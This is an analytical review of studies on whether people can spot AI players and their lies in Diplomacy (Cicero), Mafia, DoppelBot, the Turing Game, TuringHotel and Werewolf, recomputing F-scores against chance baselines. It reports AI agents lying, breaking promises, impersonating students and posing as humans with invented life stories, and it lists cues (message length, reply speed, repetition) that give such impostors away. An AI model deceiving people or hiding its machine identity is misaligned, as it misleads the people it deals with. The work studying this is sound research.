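Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 Diplomacy games in which the human players knew from the start that a computer was playing. The players guessed which opponents were human and marked messages they thought were lies. By the end of a game, their average F-score for identifying Cicero was 0.81. However, Cicero filled most of the seats, so someone who called every opponent a machine might have scored as well. The players suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as other people. Nobody recorded which of Cicero's messages were lies, so it is unknown how often these suspicions were correct.

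### Two to four humans at a table of seven

Each game had two to four human players, and Cicero took the remaining seats. Over the 24 games, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each turn allowed ten minutes for negotiation, twice as long as in the league where Meta had tested Cicero. Some players had played with Cicero in an earlier game.

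The players entered their planned moves before each negotiation, marked every message they sent or received, and guessed which opponents were machines. Unlike in the earlier games between humans, senders could also mark a message as "neutral". The humans wrote 7,395 messages and Cicero wrote 20,270, about two thirds of them to other copies of itself.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had been equally likely to win. For every power, Cicero averaged more supply centres than the humans who played it. The difference was largest for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 centres at the end and the humans 1.0, and smallest for Italy, where the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

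These wins are weak evidence that Cicero's messages fooled anyone. The researchers also ran 180 games with seven Ciceros, three of which could send messages. Some of these sent their normal messages, while others sent random ones from old games. The content made no clear difference to the results. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Content also hardly mattered in Meta's own simulations.

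### How good is an F-score of 0.81?

The players' average F-score for identifying Cicero was 0.58 after the first turn and rose throughout the game to 0.81 at the end. People playing against Cicero for the first time finished at 0.77, and returning players did better. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans can identify Cicero "reliably (but not perfectly)", and that it can no longer pass as human once people know that such programs exist.

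That conclusion depends on what a player could score without any skill, which the authors do not report. It can be estimated by arithmetic from the number of seats. Each of the 69 human seats had six opponents, which makes 414 pairings of a human with an opponent. The number of these opponents that were Ciceros depends on how the humans were spread over the games:

- With 3 games of two humans and 21 games of three, 282 of the 414 opponents were Ciceros, or 68%.
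- With 13 games of two humans, 1 of three and 10 of four, 262 were Ciceros, or 63%.

These are the two extremes that fit the published totals. With these shares, always answering "machine" would give an F-score on machines of 0.78 to 0.81. Scoring each player separately and then averaging gives 0.76 to 0.81.

An F-score can also be the average of two scores, one for finding the machines and one for finding the humans. A player who always answers "machine" finds no humans, so the second score is zero and the average is only about 0.4. The table compares the two methods for several hypothetical players.

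| Way of answering | F-score on machines | Average of F-scores on machines and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each opponent | 0.56–0.58 | 0.48–0.49 |
| "Machine" every time | 0.78–0.81 | 0.39–0.41 |
| Right about 76% of machines and 76% of humans | 0.80–0.81 | 0.74–0.75 |
| Right about 82% of machines and 82% of humans | 0.85–0.86 | 0.80–0.81 |

Wongkamjan and colleagues do not say which method they used. The caption of their graph describes players as identifying others "as Cicero", which suggests that they used the F-score on machines but doesn't confirm it.

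If the researchers did calculate the F-score for identifying machines, players with no skill could have produced these results. Suppose a player faces four Ciceros and two humans. On the first turn she calls three opponents machines and is right about two of them, which is the average result of guessing. Her precision is 2/3, her recall is 1/2 and her F-score is 0.57. By the last turn she calls all six opponents machines, and her F-score is 0.80. It has risen by about as much as the real average did, although she never learned to tell a human from a machine.

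A player who correctly identified three quarters of the machines and three quarters of the humans could also get the same final score. The paper doesn't report how many humans were mistaken for Cicero, which would distinguish the two cases.

The conclusion is much stronger if the F-score is an average over both groups. Guessing at random would score about 0.49 and giving the same answer every time about 0.4. To reach 0.81, a player would need to identify four in five opponents correctly. A score of 0.81 calculated only on humans would also show skill, because calling every opponent human would score at most 0.54.

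The higher scores of returning players are similarly ambiguous. These players may have learned how Cicero writes, or that it tends to fill most of the seats. Only the first lesson would help them in a game with one machine and five other humans.

The players were not very confident. In a survey with 42 responses, 12 agreed that they could identify all the AIs, 14 disagreed and 16 were neutral. Identifying all of them is a strict test, since a player who recognised four Ciceros out of five should disagree.

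The players' behavior is better evidence that they had some ability to identify Cicero. They lied to it more often than to humans, and they doubted its messages more. They could have reacted to strange messages without concluding that a machine wrote them, but it would be surprising if people who treated Cicero and humans so differently could not tell them apart at all. They probably had some skill, though the published score can't show how much.

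### Possible clues

The number of messages may have been one clue to which players were machines. Cicero appears to have sent each human opponent about 25 to 27 messages per game, while humans sent each other 15 to 17, based on dividing the message totals by the possible pairings. A player could notice that some opponents wrote more than others, especially when several Ciceros were in the same game.

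The content of Cicero's messages could also have revealed that it was a machine. Jonathan May, who co-wrote the study, said in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024), an article from the University of Southern California, "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage." In his view, Cicero repeated the sort of thing that Diplomacy players say, whether or not it matched what Cicero was doing.

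A later experiment, reported in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), offers some indirect support. It used Cicero to suggest moves and messages to human players. Experienced players accepted 3.4% of 2,912 suggested messages and beginners 6.3% of 1,413, so people rarely wanted to send what Cicero would have written in their place.

The low acceptance rates overstate the difference in style, however, because many players sent something close to the advice in their own words. One turned "bounce in Galicia again?" into "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?" Others had a different plan, such as a player controlling Italy who had just taken Warsaw from Russia. The player received suggestions for deflecting Russia's questions, including "I thought you were lying", but ignored them and asked Turkey for military support.

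### Lies that players suspected and lies that they caught

The next table groups the messages by sender and receiver. Each percentage is a share of the messages sent in that direction. Wongkamjan and colleagues report lower figures for the humans' lies because they divide them by all the messages that humans sent.

| Direction | Messages | Sender marked as lie | Receiver marked as lie | Detected broken commitments |
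|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 273 (5.3%) | no marks | 63 (1.2%) |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | no marks | 1,005 (14.4%) | 53 (0.76%) |

Only the messages between humans were marked by both sender and receiver. Receivers suspected 162 of these messages, including 5 of the 45 lies, which gives a recall of 11%, a precision of 3% and an F-score of about 0.05. This result is hardly distinguishable from guessing, since someone who flagged 162 messages at random would catch about 3 lies on average, and 5 or more about one time in five.

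The paper reports the 5 caught lies as 0.2% of all messages between humans. A perfect lie detector would have scored only 2% on this measure.

Receivers in the human-only games of Peskov and colleagues had done better, with a recall of 20% and a precision of 25% in the two test games. Receivers may have done worse in the games with Cicero because lies between humans were rarer and because players had to handle a stream of messages from three to five machines within ten minutes. With only 45 lies, chance could also account for some of the difference.

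Knowing that machines were playing, but not which players they were, may have made people more suspicious of everyone. In the human-only games that Peskov and colleagues used to train their models, receivers marked about 4% of messages as lies. In the games with machines, receivers marked 7% of the messages from other humans as lies, although those humans lied less. The two studies used different players and slightly different marking rules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

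Wongkamjan and colleagues also had experts judge messages from four of the games. Of 1,868 messages that humans had received, the experts considered 12 to be lies. The receivers had marked 289 messages as lies, including 5 of those 12.

| | Experts saw a lie | Experts saw no lie |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver marked a lie | 5 | 284 |
| Receiver marked no lie | 7 | 1,572 |

By this standard, the players caught 5 of the 12 lies (42%), while random marking at the same rate would have caught about 2. The players may therefore have had some ability to notice the lies that experts could see, but their precision was below 2%, so they also made a great many false accusations. Twelve lies are too few for a firm estimate, and the table does not separate Cicero's messages from those of humans.

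The experts also disagreed with the senders about which messages were lies. In a sample of 1,611 messages sent by humans, the senders had marked 75 as lies and the experts identified 16, but only 3 were in both groups. A lie-detection score therefore depends a good deal on who decides which messages are lies.

### Excess suspicion of Cicero

Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from humans. In the survey, 19 of 42 respondents agreed that human players communicated transparently, while 7 said the same of the AI players.

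The number of false alarms among the 1,005 accusations against Cicero is unknown, as is the number of deceptive messages that players believed. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* says Cicero's makers intentionally removed its ability to lie. If that were literally true, every accusation would be a false alarm. But Meta's researchers acknowledged that some of Cicero's messages contradicted its plans, so some accusations may have been correct.

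Receivers may have marked some messages as lies because they found them confusing. They could choose only "truth" or "lie", so they could not mark an incoherent promise as nonsense. Calling it a lie would then be a sensible warning not to rely on the message, even if it was not a lie by any definition.

Prejudice against machines could have the same effect. A player who had decided that Austria was a Cicero might doubt everything Austria said, true or false. The researchers collected both identity guesses and lie marks, so they could have tested this by comparing the Ciceros that players recognised with those they took for humans, but they report no such comparison.

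The players also followed Cicero's suggestions less readily than those of other people. The researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the receiver's final orders included the suggested move but the orders entered before the negotiation did not. Humans persuaded other humans in 21.1% of attempts, and Cicero persuaded humans in 10.9%. Distrust may explain part of the gap, but Cicero's suggestions could also have been less useful to the receivers. In the survey, 22 of 42 respondents disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs.

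### Measuring broken commitments

Cicero's lies were not labeled, so Wongkamjan and colleagues compared its words with its moves. They first translated each message into Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that records who is doing what in a sentence. Human annotators had worked through 8,878 utterances from Diplomacy games to train the translation program. About half of these utterances, such as "Lemme think about your idea", contained no information about moves.

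The measure then checks whether the sender carried out the move in the message. Let a be a move that player i promises to player j, and let A be the set of orders that player i finally submits. The measure is

BC(a, A) = 1 if a is not in A, and 0 if a is in A

Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as a promise. In one game, Germany asked France to help keep Burgundy clear, and France answered "Yes, we can do that". France then moved into Burgundy, so BC is 1. The French player had marked the answer as true, which suggests the player later changed their mind.

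By this measure, Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to humans, and humans broke commitments in 1.5% of their messages to each other. Players suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected humans, although it broke commitments about half as often.

The measure makes many mistakes, though. In a test on 4,792 messages, it flagged 39, and experts agreed with 20 of them. The experts also found 8 broken commitments that it had missed, so its precision was 0.51 and its recall was 0.71.

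Some of the false alarms came from bad translations. Italy once told Turkey that it would retreat from Serbia to Budapest if dislodged. The program translated this as a promise to move to Serbia and recorded a broken commitment when Italy did not move there. It could also produce a made-up move from a short reply such as "Sure".

These errors could make the difference between humans and Cicero look larger or smaller than it is. The test produced 19 false alarms, about 0.4% of messages. If that rate applied equally to everyone, subtracting it would make Cicero's rate even lower relative to the human rate. If the program misread casual human English more often than Cicero's messages, some of the apparent difference would come from those errors. The test results do not separate human messages from Cicero's.

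Even a perfect version of the program would miss much of the deception in Diplomacy. In one game, a human playing Italy insincerely agreed to an alliance with a Cicero playing Turkey, but the message included no specific move that the program could check. The program also looked back only one message, so it could miss an agreement that players reached over a long conversation. In one such case, France and Germany agreed to keep their border clear, but Germany then moved into the Ruhr.

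More recent work suggests that broken commitments can be a poor measure of how much an AI deceives. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a four-player game of conquest in which players negotiate privately and can break their deals. The researchers inferred whether a message was deceptive from the rationale the AI players wrote for their actions. In games between AIs, a mixed group of models sent at least one deceptive message in 20.2% of negotiations, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31.2%.

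The researchers then told the AI players to deceive when necessary. The share of negotiations with a deceptive message rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, but the share of agreements they kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%. Counting only broken deals would have missed most of the increase in deception. Cicero's low rate therefore shows that it usually made the moves it had promised, but not how often it misled people in other ways.

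O'Neill and colleagues also ran 82 games, each with one human and three AI opponents. The humans kept 65.4% of their agreements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7% in AI-only games from the same starting positions. This agrees with the Diplomacy result that people are the less reliable partners. The study doesn't report how often the human players noticed a deception, so it can't make up for the labels missing from the Cicero games.

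An automatic lie detector could help find deceptive messages for experts to check. The one in *Should I Trust You?* looks for offers that are too good to be true. It estimates how attractive an offer would be if the sender kept it, how much the receiver would lose if the sender broke it, and how much the sender would gain if the receiver went along. It combines these three values with the wording of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages between humans, it caught 19 of 80 lies and wrongly flagged one truthful message.

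The same detector flagged 1.4% of messages in a sample from Meta's collection of Diplomacy games, which includes messages from humans and from Cicero. Reviewers compared the flagged promises with the final orders and agreed with the detector 73% of the time. They did not search the other messages for lies, and the results don't separate human senders from Cicero. There is still no count of Cicero's lies to compare with its opponents' suspicions.

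### Humans lied more to Cicero

The human players marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (5.3%), and 45 of their messages to other humans (2.0%). The counts differ partly because the players wrote more than twice as many messages to Cicero.

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that the players lied strategically because they believed Cicero would not hold a grudge. Lying to a machine may also have felt less unpleasant, or the players may have been repaying Cicero for lies they thought it had told. The counts don't show which of these motives the players had.

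The published figures show that people lied more to Cicero than to other humans, but they do not quite show Lee's claim that people lied more once they had recognised it as an AI. The figures group messages by their actual recipient, so messages from a player who mistook Cicero for a human still count as messages to Cicero. The difference does suggest that many players treated Cicero as a distinct kind of opponent.

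The same players broke detected commitments to Cicero slightly less often than to each other, in 1.2% of messages compared with 1.5%. They may have lied to Cicero mainly about alliances and intentions, which this measure cannot capture. The small difference may also mean nothing, because the detection program was often wrong.

### Did telling the players make the difference?

No league player accused Cicero of being a machine during Meta's 40 covert games, while the players in these 24 games reached an F-score of 0.81. The two studies differ in much more than whether players knew that a machine was playing, so these results don't show that this knowledge makes Cicero easy to spot.

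The second group had to guess about every opponent, while league players could keep any suspicion to themselves. Wongkamjan and colleagues say Meta's team asked players afterwards whether any opponent was a computer, but Meta's published account of the games reports no answers to such a question. The effect of disclosure therefore can't be measured by comparing the lack of voiced suspicion in the league with the F-score.

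The players' experience also differed, because some players in the 24 games knew they had faced Cicero before, while the league players who met it repeatedly had not been told. First-time players in the disclosed games still reached an F-score of 0.77, so earlier games were probably not essential for detection. This conclusion also depends on how the F-score was calculated, because a first-time player who always answered "machine" would score about 0.77.

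The number of machines may have mattered just as much. In the league, one Cicero played against six humans, so an odd message might look like one person's habit. In the disclosed games, a human faced three to five Ciceros that all wrote the same way, and had twice as long each turn to compare their messages.

A study could isolate the effect of disclosure by running games with one Cicero and six humans, telling players in half the games that a machine is playing, and asking every player the same question after the last turn.

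## Finding the machine in Mafia and group-chat games

In four experiments, people tried to pick out the machines in a group chat. They usually did better than chance, though some of the published figures overstate or understate their accuracy. In the one clear exception, Mafia players who had often identified a small language model identified a larger one only about as often as they would have by guessing.

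### Four games with hidden machines

Eckhaus and colleagues ran 21 Mafia games with 64 people, who played 2.25 games each on average, and put one AI player in each game. They told everyone that one player was an AI, but not which one, and gave all the players new names in every game. The AI player ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024.

Anyone in the chat could write at any moment, so the program had to determine when to speak as well as what to say. In the first of two stages, it gave the model the chat so far and had it choose whether to send a message now or wait. If the AI player had written less than an even share of the messages, such as one in eight with eight active players, the prompt included an instruction to be more talkative. If it had written more, the instruction was to let the others have their turn.

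If the model chose to send a message, it received a second prompt to write one short, casual sentence without punctuation, in the style of the other players. The program then waited one second per word to simulate typing, so a ten-word message appeared ten seconds after the model wrote it. By then, the conversation might have moved on.

After each game, the human players named the player they thought was the AI. The published version of the study by Eckhaus and colleagues covers 33 games and includes a second AI player that runs on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B.

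In the other three games, the players' main task is to find the machines or the humans. Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Impostors*, tested a game called DoppelBot with middle-school students. Three students sit at laptops in the same room and chat under code names with three AI players, each of which impersonates one of them. Before the game, each student enters a name, school grade, favourite animal, hobby and fun fact for their AI impersonator to use. Each round has an icebreaker question and 100 seconds of chat, after which the students vote on who is an AI. Anyone with a majority of the votes leaves the game. The students have three rounds to remove all the AIs.

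The doubles ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For every new message, the model first judged whether the double should respond. If so, it wrote a plain reply and then rewrote it in the style of the student's messages. "No, I am the real Carlos" might become "nah fam its me fr fr". The researchers tried the game with 29 students at a school event, then studied it over two days of a summer camp with 33 registered children.

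Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues describe the Turing Game in the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). Two humans and a bot talk for as long as they like, and each human then accuses one of the other two of being the machine. The humans win only if both are right, so each has to convince the other that they are human. An earlier paper, *The Turing Game*, covers the game's public launch at the Ars Electronica Festival in September 2024.

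In TuringHotel (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*), four participants share a chat room for three minutes, and then each names the ones they think are human. The study had 17 people and 19 AI players, which ran on four openly available models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Participants didn't know how many humans were in their room, and a person could be the only one.

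### How the results compare with guessing

The table sets each result beside what a player could achieve without any skill.

| Game | Players | Model | What the humans knew | Result without skill | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia, Eckhaus and colleagues | 6–11 humans, 1 AI | Llama-3.1-8B | One player was an AI | 15% | 59.6% named the AI |
| Mafia, Eckhaus and colleagues | Several humans, 1 AI | Llama-3.3-70B | One player was an AI | About 15% | Under 15% named the AI |
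| DoppelBot, day 1, Schumacher and colleagues | 3 humans, 3 AIs | GPT-4o-mini | Half the players were AIs | 60% in the first round | 79.3% of votes were for AIs |
| DoppelBot, day 2, Schumacher and colleagues | 3 humans, 3 AIs | GPT-4o-mini | Half the players were AIs | 60% in the first round | 86.7% of votes were for AIs |
| Turing Game, Lewandowski and colleagues | 2 humans, 1 AI | Three bots, models not named | One player was an AI | 25% | Both humans were right in 76.1% of decided games |
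| TuringHotel, Di Maio and colleagues | 4 in all, in varying mixtures | Four models, 7–20 billion parameters | AIs took part, number unknown | About 72%, by calling everyone an AI | 72.1% accuracy |

In the first 21 games run by Eckhaus and colleagues, about 60% of people's answers correctly named the AI player. A game had 7.86 players on average, so each person chose among 6.86 others, and a random guess would be right only 14.6% of the time. People filled 144 seats in these games. If they all answered, about 86 answers were correct, compared with the 21 expected from guessing. Eckhaus and colleagues still conclude from these games that people "struggle to detect the agent", and about 40% of the answers were wrong.

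Suppose that a share k of the players recognised the AI for certain and the rest guessed. Then

k + (1 − k) × 0.146 = 0.596

which gives k = 0.53. The result is what one would expect if about half the players knew the answer and the other half had no idea. That is hardly perfect detection, but it is far from blending in.

The 144 answers were not independent, because several people judged the same AI player in each game and many took part more than once. They are therefore weaker evidence than 144 independent answers would be, but the gap between 15% and 60% is still too wide to dismiss.

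"Struggle" better describes the results for the larger model, which players correctly identified in fewer than 15% of cases, about the same as guessing. The model's greater ability may not be the reason, because the two models played in different games. If the larger model played in the 12 added games, it wrote only 64 messages, or about 5 per game, compared with 10 per game for the smaller one. The humans would then have had less text to judge, which alone could have made the machine harder to find.

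In the first round of DoppelBot, each student chooses among five others, three of whom are AIs, so a random vote is right 60% of the time. This chance rate changes as players leave, falling to 50% if the group has removed one AI or rising to 75% if it has removed one human. The published accuracies of 79.3% and 86.7% combine all these situations.

Each student could also recognise their own AI double without guessing, because it claimed to be them. Voting for it was always correct, even if they couldn't tell any of the others apart. However, if all three students voted this way, each double would get one vote and stay in the game. To win, a student had to persuade at least one other student to vote for the same AI.

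The accuracy of the votes therefore depends on trust and persuasion as well as detection. Schumacher and colleagues analyse 215 votes from about 25 games, judging by their message totals. Three matching votes in a round may reflect one student's judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that students may have followed the group.

In the Turing Game, two humans guessing at random would both be right 25% of the time. In practice, both were right in 76.1% of games. This means that individual humans were right between 76% and 88% of the time on average. The low end assumes the two were always right or wrong together, and the high end assumes every lost game had only one mistaken human.

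These results leave out many games. According to Lewandowski and colleagues, humans won 47.7% of all games, the machine won 15.0%, and a human surrendered in 25.4%. The outcome of the remaining 12% or so isn't stated. The 76.1% exaggerates people's ability if they surrendered because they couldn't identify the machine, but it may be about right if they were bored or had to leave.

TuringHotel's accuracy of 72.1% is less impressive than it seems. Di Maio and colleagues compare it with a chance rate of 12.5%, because there are eight ways to label the other three participants in a room as human or AI. They say an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else. But they also report precision, recall and a separate accuracy for each AI model. Those figures make more sense if they scored each participant separately, in which case the chance rate would be 50%.

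On that reading, the 72.1% can be checked against a constant answer. The players' precision was 0.50, so for every human they correctly named, they wrongly named one AI. Write TP for the humans they named, FP for the AIs they named and FN for the humans they missed. Then FP = TP, and

errors = FP + FN = TP + FN = number of humans

Someone who called every participant an AI would also make one error per human, so the players were no more accurate than someone who always gave that answer. Their accuracy implies that about 28% of the participants they judged were human.

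They did have some skill, though. They named 66% of the humans (a recall of 0.658) but, by the same arithmetic, only about 25% of the AIs. Random naming would pick out both groups equally often. These estimates are rough because there were only 17 people.

### Clues in the messages

The AI players' messages were longer than the humans' in all three studies that report message length. In Mafia, the smaller model averaged 10.7 words per message and humans 4.2. In TuringHotel, humans averaged 5.3 words and the AIs more than three times as many. The DoppelBot students wrote about 9 characters per message and their AI doubles about 33.

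The Mafia players could have made better use of message length. If players' average message lengths followed bell curves with the published means and spreads, naming whoever wrote the longest messages would have found the AI about 85% of the time. The true distributions were probably less regular, but this rule would still have had a good chance of beating the players' 60%.

Several things could explain why players did not use message length to spot the AI. An eleven-word message isn't strange in itself, and seven people's averages are hard to track during two minutes of chat. The players were also trying to find the mafia, and the researchers asked them about the AI only after the game. Some spoke English as a second language, which may have made slightly odd wording seem less suspicious.

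Eckhaus and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on numerical representations of the messages. It separated the AI's messages from human ones with an F-score of 0.98, which suggests that the players overlooked clear evidence. But the score may overstate how well the classifier can tell them apart. The AI wrote only 211 of the 2,558 messages, so if the F-score measures how well the classifier recognised human messages, a program that called every message human would score 0.96. The researchers also do not describe testing the classifier on messages outside its training data. In addition, the training messages were labelled as human or AI, and the players had no such labels to learn from.

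The AI players also repeated themselves more. In Mafia, the AI sent an average of 1.0 repeated messages per game, compared with 0.4 for a human. One DoppelBot student noticed a double that kept writing "No, don't vote for me!", and another remembered one that repeatedly said it wanted to be a vet.

The number of messages was less useful, because whether the AIs wrote more than the humans varied from game to game. The Mafia program kept the AI close to the human rate, at 4.3 messages per daytime phase compared with 4.5. In TuringHotel the AIs sent about 3.5 times as many messages as the humans, while in DoppelBot the students wrote about twice as many as their AI doubles.

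Students identified some of the AI players in DoppelBot by how fast they replied. They noticed that an AI was often the first to answer the icebreaker, and one student said of a double's rapid denials, "Nobody can type that fast." The typing delay in Mafia removed this clue. After learning which player was the AI, Mafia players rated it on a scale of 1 to 5, giving it 3.2 for timing and 2.6 for resemblance to a human.

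An AI player can send a message at a plausible time but say something that doesn't fit the moment. In one Mafia game, an AI called Jackie wrote, 18 seconds after the chat opened, that it was still thinking about the order in which someone had been named, and soon added that it was still working out its thoughts. Another player replied, "Jackie still thinking? we just started". That player had noticed something odd, but might have attributed it to a person trying too hard to join in.

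Spelling was another clue in TuringHotel, where humans made about twice as many mistakes as the AIs. Of the four models, Qwen2.5-14B made the most spelling mistakes and was the hardest to identify. Players judged it correctly 64% of the time, compared with 74% for the easiest, gpt-oss-20b. With only four models to compare, spelling may not have been the reason. Message length was evidently not decisive, because accuracy stayed fairly steady even though one model wrote messages about twice as long as the others.

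These clues also led players to mistake humans for AIs. One DoppelBot student voted out two other students in the first round, one for sending too many messages and the other because "The human was talking like an AI." Some students treated correct grammar as a sign of a machine. Another student enjoyed pretending to be an AI, which must have made the task harder for the rest of the group.

The effort designers put into the disguise can matter more than any single clue. Most of TuringHotel's AIs had only general instructions, and one prompt described the model as a lazy AI assistant. In another experiment, reported in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges chatted with a human and GPT-4.5 at the same time and then chose which was human. They chose the model 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a humanlike character, and 36% of the time without those instructions.

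Designers had already tried such disguises on earlier models. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and Lenz, 2023) describes a game of two-minute, one-on-one chats in which the bots had invented backgrounds and made deliberate mistakes. People who were talking to a bot recognised it 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. TuringHotel may therefore overstate how well people would detect a machine whose designers had worked harder to hide it.

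### Shared knowledge and practice

Students playing DoppelBot relied less on style once they had some experience. On the second day, some asked questions that only someone in the room could answer, such as "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" Others asked for a student's full surname, which nobody had given to the program. One student asked how many people were in the chat, and an AI answered six, although the students knew that only three participants were human.

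Schumacher and colleagues measured this change by labelling the messages in 50 randomly chosen rounds. The share of messages that used information unavailable to the AI rose from 3.0% on the first day to 15.4% on the second. The share coordinating a vote rose from 12.6% to 24.4%, and the share that were irrelevant or chaotic fell from 37.7% to 9.0%. Some of the coordination was also meant to expose the machines. For example, one student told the others not to answer questions, so that an AI that answered anyway would stand out.

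The doubles had become more convincing by the second day. Beforehand, students interviewed one another and filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, and the researchers used this material to personalise the doubles. Four measures of similarity between each student's messages and the double's all increased. Several students found the imitation unsettling, and another was surprised when the double copied the extra letters added to "Lebron".

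Nevertheless, the share of correct votes rose from 79.3% on the first day to 86.7% on the second. The evidence for this improvement is weak, as a direct comparison of the two days gave a p-value of 0.10. Two researchers who labelled the players from full transcripts, without time pressure, were right 91.9% of the time for the first day and 92.3% for the second. These similar scores make it less likely that the second day's doubles were simply easier to spot.

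The paper does not give accuracy by round. It has a logistic regression in which the chance of a correct vote depends on the round, the day and the number of players left. With an average number of players left, the equation is

log-odds = 0.467 + 0.190r + 0.415d − 0.222rd

where r is the round and d is 0 on the first day and 1 on the second. On the first day, each further round multiplies the odds of a correct vote by e^0.190, or about 1.21. On the second day, the factor is e^(0.190 − 0.222), or about 0.97. The students therefore began the second day at a higher level and stayed there, as one would expect if they remembered what they had learned.

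It is less clear what the students had learned. They asked about the room more often as their accuracy rose, but they also played more calmly, coordinated their votes and understood the rules better. The researchers did not test these changes separately. The transcripts contained limited evidence for a reader who didn't know the room or the students. When the researchers asked three language models to label the players from the transcripts, the best F-score for recognising humans was 0.68, compared with 0.65 for calling every player human.

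Strangers playing online aren't in the same room, so they can't test each other with questions about things like the colour of the wall. The DoppelBot results may therefore be a better guide to how well people can spot an impostor among classmates than in an anonymous game of Mafia.

Turing Game players were not in the same room, but they could talk for as long as they chose. Humans won about 80% of games after two to three minutes or 15 to 20 messages, and longer conversations brought no clear improvement. This doesn't prove that two minutes of talk is enough, since some games may have run long because the bot was convincing.

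Experienced players may also be better at finding machines. The bot AllTalker won 24.7% of its games overall, but only 11.7% when Lewandowski and colleagues gave more weight to games between people with strong records, though they caution that the number of games was small. Returning players also scored higher in the disclosed Diplomacy games, but that could be because they had learned that most opponents were machines.

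### When finding the machine also catches a deception

Recognising the AI player in Mafia doesn't reveal which side it is on. The share of answers that named the AI player, 59.6%, therefore doesn't measure how many people saw through its claims to be innocent. Votes against AI traitors and the traitors' win rates are more relevant, although both measures have problems.

The AI player in Mafia also had no particular need to pass as human. Its prompt described it as a bot player and told it to join in without attracting constant attention, and it could win even if everyone knew it was an AI. Identifying it didn't help the human players in the game unless they wanted to vote against a machine.

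DoppelBot is different because the deception is about the AI's identity. When a double claims to be the real Carlos, a student who concludes that the writer is an AI has also rejected a false claim. The same is true in the Turing Game, where one bot was instructed to play James, a 23-year-old economics student who grew up in Manhattan. Anyone who identified the bot would also know that James's life story was made up.

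Even in these games, people can find the machine without noticing any particular lie. A student who votes against a player for typing too fast may not have considered whether its stories were true. The DoppelBot votes show only whom the students suspected. To measure lie detection, researchers would have to ask the students which statements they believed, as the Diplomacy researchers did with their message labels.

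TuringHotel falls somewhere between Mafia and DoppelBot. The task was to find the humans, but the AIs learned about the test from the same welcome message as the human guests, not from their basic instructions. One AI played a 62-year-old librarian, so it would probably make false statements about its life if asked. Another was a lazy assistant with no false identity to defend. A person who recognised the librarian as a machine would have seen through a false identity, but a person who recognised the assistant might only have noticed how it wrote.

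## When the AI plays the traitor: votes and win rates

The main studies of AI traitors report who won rather than whom players suspected, and their results conflict. In a Werewolf experiment, a specially trained AI werewolf won about as often as a human one. In a 2026 Avalon experiment, Evil teams that included AIs did far worse than all-human teams. Neither result shows how many people recognized the AI as a traitor, because a team can win or lose for many other reasons.

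### What a random vote would score

In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a seven-player version of Werewolf. Two players are werewolves. The other five are on the villagers' side and include a Seer, who checks one player each night, and a Doctor, who tries to protect one player from the werewolves' attack.

A villager who votes at random for one of the other six players picks a werewolf with probability 2/6, or 33%. More generally, if t of the n players still in the game are traitors, the probability is

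h = t/(n − 1)

The werewolves attack before the first vote, so the villagers have usually lost a player by then. If six players are left and two are werewolves, a villager who votes at random for one of the other five has a 2/5 chance of picking a werewolf. If the villagers vote out one werewolf and lose one of their own the next night, one werewolf remains among four players, and the chance falls to 1/3. Anyone who averages votes over a whole game therefore has to calculate the chance rate for each vote separately.

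The traitors' own votes also distort the figure. Suppose the four villagers who survive the first night vote at random, while both werewolves vote against villagers. On average, 1.6 of the six votes, or 27%, will be against a werewolf. The group seems to do worse than chance, although the villagers voted at random. Some traitors also vote against each other. Xu and colleagues describe an AI werewolf that voted against its partner, whom the Seer had accused, because defending a doomed partner would look suspicious.

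If one of the two traitors is an AI and the other is human, a random vote is half as likely to pick the AI as to pick a traitor. With six players left, the chance of picking the AI is 20%.

Votes before the first elimination are the clearest evidence of how well players detect roles. At that point, all the villagers face the same odds, and most have only one round of discussion to judge from. Later votes also depend on earlier votes and on who died during the night. The werewolves may have killed the players who suspected them, leaving voters who are worse at spotting werewolves.

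Even the first vote isn't a pure measure of how well players detect deception, because the Seer has already checked one player and had a one in three chance of finding a werewolf. A study should therefore exclude the Seer's vote and note whether the Seer told the others the result. There may also be few votes to count. In a sample game printed by Xu and colleagues, three of the six survivors abstain on the first day, and the record lists only one vote against the player who is eliminated.

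### Why a win rate is a poor substitute

Suppose the villagers can't detect werewolves at all and draw lots each day to decide whom to eliminate. If the Doctor never saves anyone, the villagers win only by drawing a werewolf on the first day and the other one on the second:

2/6 × 1/4 = 1/12, or about 8%

If the Doctor protects himself every night and the werewolves choose their victims at random, they sometimes attack him and nobody dies, which can give the villagers an extra day. The werewolves' win rate then falls from 92% to about 84%, although the villagers are no better at spotting them.

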